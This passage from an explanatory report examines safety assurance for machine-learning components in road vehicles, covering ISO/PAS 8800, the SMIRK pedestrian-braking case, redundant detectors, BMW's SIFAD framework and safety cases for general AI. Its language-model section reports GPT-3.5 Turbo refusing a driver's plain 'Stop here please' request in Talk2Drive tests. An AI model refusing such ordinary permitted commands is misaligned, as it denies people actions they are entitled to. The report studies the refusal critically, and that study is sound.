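| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the staff who drew the boxes and checked random samples |
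| Every British sign has equally many samples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| Samples cover every realistic combination of conditions | Added artificial fog, glare and rain |

Removing German signs from the data does not add the missing British ones. The listed conditions are also hard to cover because they combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways, or about 74,000 for 43 classes of sign. Even if half of these combinations never occur, 52,000 images would average fewer than two for each remaining combination, so much of the evidence has to come from artificial images. The team used generative AI to produce images with glare and rain, and checked random samples of them.

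To save effort, the developers started with a network from a self-driving truck. They trained it further, so the safety evidence from the truck no longer applies. They trained many candidates and chose the one that best balanced missed signs against false detections.

People who had not developed the network prepared the verification data, including difficult combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

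Hawkins wants this test to help show that the network sees stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. But he reports no comparison with drivers and does not convert the haze level into road visibility. In a simple model of fog, the share of fog colour in the image of an object at distance *d* is 1 − e^(−3*d*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility. If a haze level of 0.5 means an equal mix of image and fog colour, it corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away. At a visibility of 100 metres, the haze level for the same sign would be about 0.9, far above the range in which the network passed. Hawkins mentions one remedy, restricting the vehicle to driving in fog up to a certain level.

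### One score for three requirements

Hawkins notes that engineers must justify the threshold of 0.90, which would be difficult. Suppose a network finds 90 per cent of stop signs with no false detections, but never finds the other 10 per cent. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, even though it misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows.

Overlap is also a poor measure of position. A box that is 10 per cent too wide and too tall still has an overlap of 0.83, which many tests would count as correct. But a vehicle that estimates distance from the sign's apparent size would judge a sign 80 metres away to be about 73 metres away, an error of about 7 metres when only 1.2 is permitted.

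The engineers need to know that any overlap good enough to pass the score also meets the distance requirement. Hawkins proposes to show that any overlap bad enough to fail the score also breaks the distance requirement, which does not establish this. It would be simpler to test the three requirements separately and use the composite score only to compare candidates during development.

### Ten frames of one sign

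A network that meets the 95 per cent requirement may still miss too many signs. Safety on the road depends on whether the vehicle detects a sign at all, and it has many frames in which to do so.

The decision component has to wait for several detections before the vehicle brakes, because at ten frames a second, a false detection in one per cent of frames means one every ten seconds on average. Suppose the vehicle gets ten frames of a stop sign, and the network misses the sign in 5 per cent of frames. The table gives the probability that the vehicle fails to stop under different rules. In the last column the errors are fully correlated, so the network detects a sign either in all ten frames or in none.

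| Detections needed to brake | Errors independent | Errors fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 |
| At least 5 of 10 | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 20 |
| At least 8 of 10 | 1 in 87 | 1 in 20 |

For the first row, the probability is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, if the errors are independent, and 0.05 if they are fully correlated. Both networks meet the requirement of 95 per cent per frame. On a route with 20 stop signs every 1,000 miles, the network with fully correlated errors would miss one of the 20 on average.

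Real errors lie somewhere in between, but they can be strongly correlated, because a branch or fog obscuring a sign is still there a tenth of a second later. To measure the correlation, engineers have to test the network on complete approaches to signs and count the signs it misses. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than one sign in 1,000.

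### Where the component's target comes from

Hawkins's example starts from a number of acceptable misses that the vehicle engineers have already set. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes too much about how the number of acceptable misses is set. In their view, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 adequately explains how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its components.

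The problem is smaller when a driver supervises. For a lane-keeping system, engineers can use a simple limiter to prevent violent steering and rely on the driver to correct gentler errors. They can then measure the rate of remaining failures, for example one per 1,000 hours, in road tests of the whole vehicle. When the driver is not watching, the components that detect and respond to danger have to be much more reliable, and engineers need a reliability target for each one.

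The stop-sign example supports the objection, although one could answer that the gap lies in the other two standards, since ISO deliberately left hazard analysis out of the specification. Whether 95 per cent per frame is enough depends on how errors cluster, which engineers learn only by testing the network. They therefore cannot set the component's target before development and leave it unchanged. Reporting insufficiencies back to the vehicle engineers helps, but it does not give them a method for recalculating the target. Werling and colleagues use statistical simulation of the whole system for this.

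A new international project under joint Chinese and American leadership is meant to provide such targets. The Chinese state broadcaster CRI reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that the project starts from a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours of automated driving, which engineers would divide among AI subsystems and scenarios. This limit is ten times the highest rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 allows. CRI does not say whether the project counts only dangerous failures, and if it counts others too, the two limits are not comparable.

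### Language models in the car

Hawkins's developers chose their own training data, but a carmaker that buys access to a large language model usually cannot, and may not know what the data were. The carmaker then cannot carry out most of the specification's data lifecycle.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examine what ISO/PAS 8800 offers for such models, concentrating on value alignment. The specification defines this as behaviour in line with human values and with what people intend the system to do. In a few short passages, it suggests measures including adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, and reward modelling, in which developers train a model on ratings of its answers. Feakins and colleagues find this guidance incomplete. Reward modelling is expensive, and the company that makes the model mostly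 controls it. For a carmaker, specifying values may amount to writing instructions in the model's prompt, and nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for a safety function.

They also tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the vehicle. Four models each received 30 requests. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. The other three models, all much newer, chose to stop. The test shows that such a refusal can happen but is too small to show how common refusals are.

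The refusal is also weak evidence for the criticism of the alignment guidance. Engineers can treat a refused stop as a missed detection, then test for it and guard against it without settling questions about values. A dangerous request to speed up is a better example, because the system has to weigh the driver's wishes against other people's safety.

Delay was a more general problem. The fastest model took an average of 1.8 seconds to turn speech into a command, and a car at 100 km/h travels 51 metres in that time. The slowest response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds.

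### The standards in late 2026

ISO plans to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a full standard with several parts. In October 2026 it registered projects for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on requirements for any kind of AI. Requirements specific to machine learning will follow in later parts. Work had begun by June on two technical reports, which the German standards institute DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

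ISO has also published ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies the ISO/PAS 8800 framework to those systems.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. Voting on Part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) and on Part 3, which covers software, closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition adopts the technology classes. According to the British Standards Institution's draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software without additions, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft provides no route for class III software, although engineers may still use SILs for the hardware that runs it. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as permitting no AI, so on that reading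 the new edition would admit some neural networks for the first time.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 succeeds ISO/IEC TR 5469, which only described methods. Part 1 will contain requirements, and Part 2 will contain guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If IEC 61508 comes out first, its rule for class II will depend on an unfinished document.

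The third edition of ISO 26262 is further away. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is a working draft, and another part finished a round of comments at the same stage in March 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the edition would adapt Part 6's software requirements to machine learning and come out in 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because working drafts still have to go through committee, public enquiry and final approval.

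## How far can a safety case show that a learned component is safe?

ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument but leaves its content to each project. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building one in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, and each produces an argument that becomes part of the safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and published the safety case with its code and data. They believe they were the first outside the York team to apply the whole method.

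| Stage | What the engineers do | What the argument must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system, its operating conditions and the component's role | The component's safety requirements follow from the system's hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for the model | The measurable requirements capture the original ones |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate sets for development, internal tests and verification | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
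| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it internally | The chosen model meets its requirements on the internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that played no part in training | It also meets them on independent data |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the whole system | The system meets its safety requirements in realistic scenarios |

The first argument assumes that the vehicle's engineers have set the right safety requirements. Neither AMLAS nor ISO/PAS 8800 explains how to derive these requirements from an acceptable risk.

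### An emergency brake in a simulator

The brake, SMIRK, exists only in a driving simulator. A radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, a second network rejects the image if it looks too unlike the training data, and a few rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both tests, the car brakes as hard as it can.

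Borg and colleagues limited the operational design domain (ODD) to a rural road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian, who must be upright. They identified two hazards, failing to detect a pedestrian and braking for something else. The driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian but can do nothing about an unwarranted emergency stop.

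Several of the numerical requirements came from earlier publications. The required detection rate of 93 per cent, for instance, came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that such values worked for SMIRK but did not calculate them from an acceptable accident rate.

The developers trained the network on three of the simulator's eight human figures (two men and a woman) and on a cylinder as an example of a harmless object. Engineers from another company then tested the network on about 209,000 images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

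| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the check, the network produced twice as many false detections as permitted. With it, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all the requirements. But the last row contradicts that conclusion. Under the written requirement, at most 1 per cent of sequences may have more than one miss, and the measured figure was 2.3 per cent. The results section instead compares that figure with a limit of 3 per cent.

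In the final tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK also passed a second round of 25 scenarios with slightly altered values. Even if these 50 runs were a random sample of real encounters, they would only show that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6 per cent of cases.

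The safety case left much unproved. The simulator contains only what someone adds to it, so the network had been exposed to almost none of the objects found on a real road. All the solid shapes shared one simplified radar signature. SMIRK missed 22 per cent of pedestrians who were partly cut off by the edge of the image. Borg and colleagues did not systematically analyse which parts of the safety case would apply to a real car, and they warn against installing SMIRK in one.

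### The construction worker

The check for unfamiliar images raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. Nobody in the training data was dressed like him, so the second network probably treated him as an unfamiliar object.

All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If the three figures appeared equally often at that distance, SMIRK missed the worker in about 8 per cent of the images, more than the 7 per cent allowed for pedestrians as a whole. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one bad image can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. SMIRK braked for the worker in every system test that included him, but he appeared in only four of the 25 basic scenarios.

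Rejecting unfamiliar input is safe when the system can respond by stopping or by handing over to a person. SMIRK responds by not braking.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated shunting. Their network detects railway signals, and a checker built from conventional image processing rejects any detection it cannot confirm. A separate safety shield uses a map of the signals and stops the train if the network detects nothing where a signal should be. The researchers ran each combination of these components 500 times.

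| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | Average distance travelled (units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Map | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Checker and map | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without protection, the train was safe because it stopped almost at once for stop signals that did not exist. The checker removed every false detection but also rejected some real stop signals, and the map could not always compensate. If the network had correctly detected a "proceed" signal that then changed to "stop", the shield no longer applied, and the train could run past the signal.

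### Three numbers instead of an image

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a component with much simpler inputs, a network that estimates an electric car's battery charge from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in the worst case go into thermal runaway. A conventional monitor therefore uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. The monitor falls under ISO 26262, and the network under ISO/PAS 8800.

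Skoglund and colleagues tested how the network reacts to a faulty sensor by fixing single bits of the input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge. There are 372 such faults (62 bits × 3 inputs × 2 values), few enough to try them all. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most, yet those faults affected the estimate least, so the size of an input error did not predict its effect.

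Nobody could list the possible faults in a camera image in this way. The battery's voltage and temperature also have known safe ranges, which a simple monitor can enforce, whereas no simple rule can recognise a pedestrian. But the battery network makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of each input, or 900 numbers in total, and no test can cover all their combinations.

The evidence is also thinner than SMIRK's. The training data came from six discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while the battery charges. Skoglund and colleagues have not yet tested the monitor, on which most of the safety argument depends. If the monitor shares a voltage sensor with the network, a fault in that sensor could give both a wrong reading.

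### Two channels and a voter

When no simple monitor exists, engineers can combine several imperfect detectors. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculate how many detectors a driverless freight train would need. They allow at most 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

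The example assumes that the train meets an obstacle, or has degraded camera images, twice a day. Published error rates suggested that any single detector would miss at least 2 per cent of obstacles, and the example uses 4 per cent. One detector would then fail 2/24 × 0.04 = 0.0033 times an hour, or about once every 12 days. To meet the limit, it could miss only about one obstacle in 800,000.

The paper's design pairs a neural network with conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply, and a voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the errors are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, which gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour. The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own figures, but both values are far above the limit.

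Gleirscher and colleagues therefore combine three such pairs, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. With six independent channels, the rate falls to 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, well within the SIL 3 limit.

This result depends on the channels' errors being independent. Suppose instead that each channel still misses 4 per cent in total, but all the channels miss certain obstacles, for example ones the same colour as the track bed, and only the remaining errors are independent.

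| Obstacles that every channel misses | Failures per hour, two channels | Failures per hour, six channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 25 (all errors shared) | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |

If all six channels miss the same obstacle once in every 10,000 obstacles, the system's miss rate is 83 times the limit. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss to show that shared errors are rare enough. They would need only about 75 without a miss to show that a single channel misses fewer than 4 per cent. Redundancy makes the channels easy to test, but engineers then need most of the evidence to show that the channels fail independently.

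Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test that takes less effort. For each image, they would identify the pixels that determined each channel's output, then check statistically whether the two patterns are independent. This is a doubtful substitute for counting joint misses, because two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, and two that rely on different pixels can still both miss a grey object at dusk.

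More channels also cause more false stops, which the calculation leaves out. If each of the six channels raised one false alarm every 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

### How much data BMW's method needs

Werling and colleagues apply the same principle to BMW's motorway system but try to model what the channels have in common. Their framework, SIFAD, starts from accident statistics and requires the car to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers, with a safety margin. Engineers then divide the permitted injury rate among hazardous scenarios.

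In one example with illustrative numbers, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane once in 50 hours of driving. If the car does not react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. The engineers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, so the system may fail in at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these encounters, or one in two million. To show this by testing the finished car, they would need about two million encounters without a failure.

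Instead, they test a camera, a radar and a laser sensor separately and let the car brake when at least two of them detect the obstacle. If a sensor misses *m* of *n* obstacles, they estimate its failure probability as (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which stays above zero even if the sensor never fails. Suppose the three sensors miss zero, one and two of 1,000 obstacles. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

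*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

if their errors are independent. Tests of the whole system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to give the same estimate. The blocked lane has a stricter target, which three equally good sensors would reach after about 2,450 encounters without a miss.

Werling and colleagues look for dependencies instead of assuming independence. For instance, radar and laser sensors can both have trouble with stationary objects, and rain shortens the detection distance while lengthening the braking distance. Experts list such influences, and test drives show which ones matter. In another constructed example, 96 runs covering every combination of four factors reveal an effect of the blocking vehicle's angle that 100 runs changing one factor at a time miss. The engineers then build the important factors into a statistical model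 and simulate many encounters to estimate the remaining risk.

The model can include only common causes that somebody has thought of and tested. If an unknown cause defeated two sensors in one encounter out of 100,000, that rate would be 20 times the allowance for the blocked lane. A test of 2,450 encounters would have only a 2.4 per cent chance of containing such a case. BMW therefore also monitors the cars in use and can switch the function off on particular stretches of road.

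### What standards and regulators accept

The older standards give little credit for this kind of redundancy. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the railway standard EN 50129 accepts it only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certifying the train under UL 4600, which allows for the remaining errors of a trained model. ISO 26262 lets engineers develop redundant channels to a lower ASIL, but only if each channel could meet the safety requirement alone. Werling and colleagues point out that channels with known error rates cannot do this, so each must keep the original ASIL.

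Regulators have nevertheless approved BMW's traffic-jam system on the basis of such evidence. BMW's engineers still used the ordinary ISO 26262 methods to guard against programming mistakes. They also found that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods with the integrity level. Following ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore weak evidence that a component is good enough for ASIL B or ASIL D.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

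Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the main criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011): the people who write them tend to look for confirming evidence, a bias that the counterclaims recommended in the 2021 whitepaper are meant to correct. Hazard analysis has the opposite aim, to find out how the system could cause harm.

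SMIRK shows how this can happen even in a careful and open project. In discussing the results for different groups, Borg and colleagues concentrate on children, whom they call the most troublesome group, and show that the requirements still hold for them. The construction worker's figures are in the same table. Using testers from another company did not prevent the oversight, but others can find it in the published data.

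Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to this problem. It aims for a safety case so thorough that no credible new information would change the verdict. Counterclaims, called defeaters, are a formal part of the case, and the team writing it must answer each one or accept it as a remaining doubt. A defeater for SMIRK could be "the check may reject people whose clothes do not appear in the training data". To answer it, the team would have had to count misses separately for each figure.

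*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cars in which a single AI system handles the whole driving task. The method's unsolved problems, according to the paper, include confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters. To address them, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues propose a template that divides development into requirements, testing and operation. For each step, the template includes questions about people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment.

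Such a checklist could prompt someone to ask about clothing. But Chen and colleagues aimed to make safety cases more complete, quicker to write and easier to understand, not to test Bloomfield and Rushby's reply. Such a test would need to compare teams that write defeaters with teams that do not. The reply is reasonable, since a written objection is harder to ignore, but a defeater helps only if somebody thinks of it.

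### Models without a fixed domain

All these cases begin with an ODD. A general-purpose language model has none, because its users may ask it for medical advice, program code or a poem. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote the 2021 whitepaper, proposed defining an ODD for such models too, because engineers cannot assess hazards without knowing where and how a system will work. A hospital could then assess a model that summarises patient records, but the result would not apply to the same model in a car.

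Developers of the most capable models want to argue that the model itself is safe before they know all its uses. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe one way to do this, an argument from inability. If a model cannot help cause a catastrophe even when skilled testers try to make it do so, its developers do not need to list every use.

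Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability avoids the problem of not having an operational design domain (ODD), but only for the harms that the testers examine. It does not show, for example, that the model gives safe medical advice. The evidence is also that testers did not find the ability, so its strength depends on how hard and how skilfully they looked. Once a model has the ability, its developers need a different argument, for instance that the model will reliably not use it. They must then again predict its behaviour in situations they have not tested.
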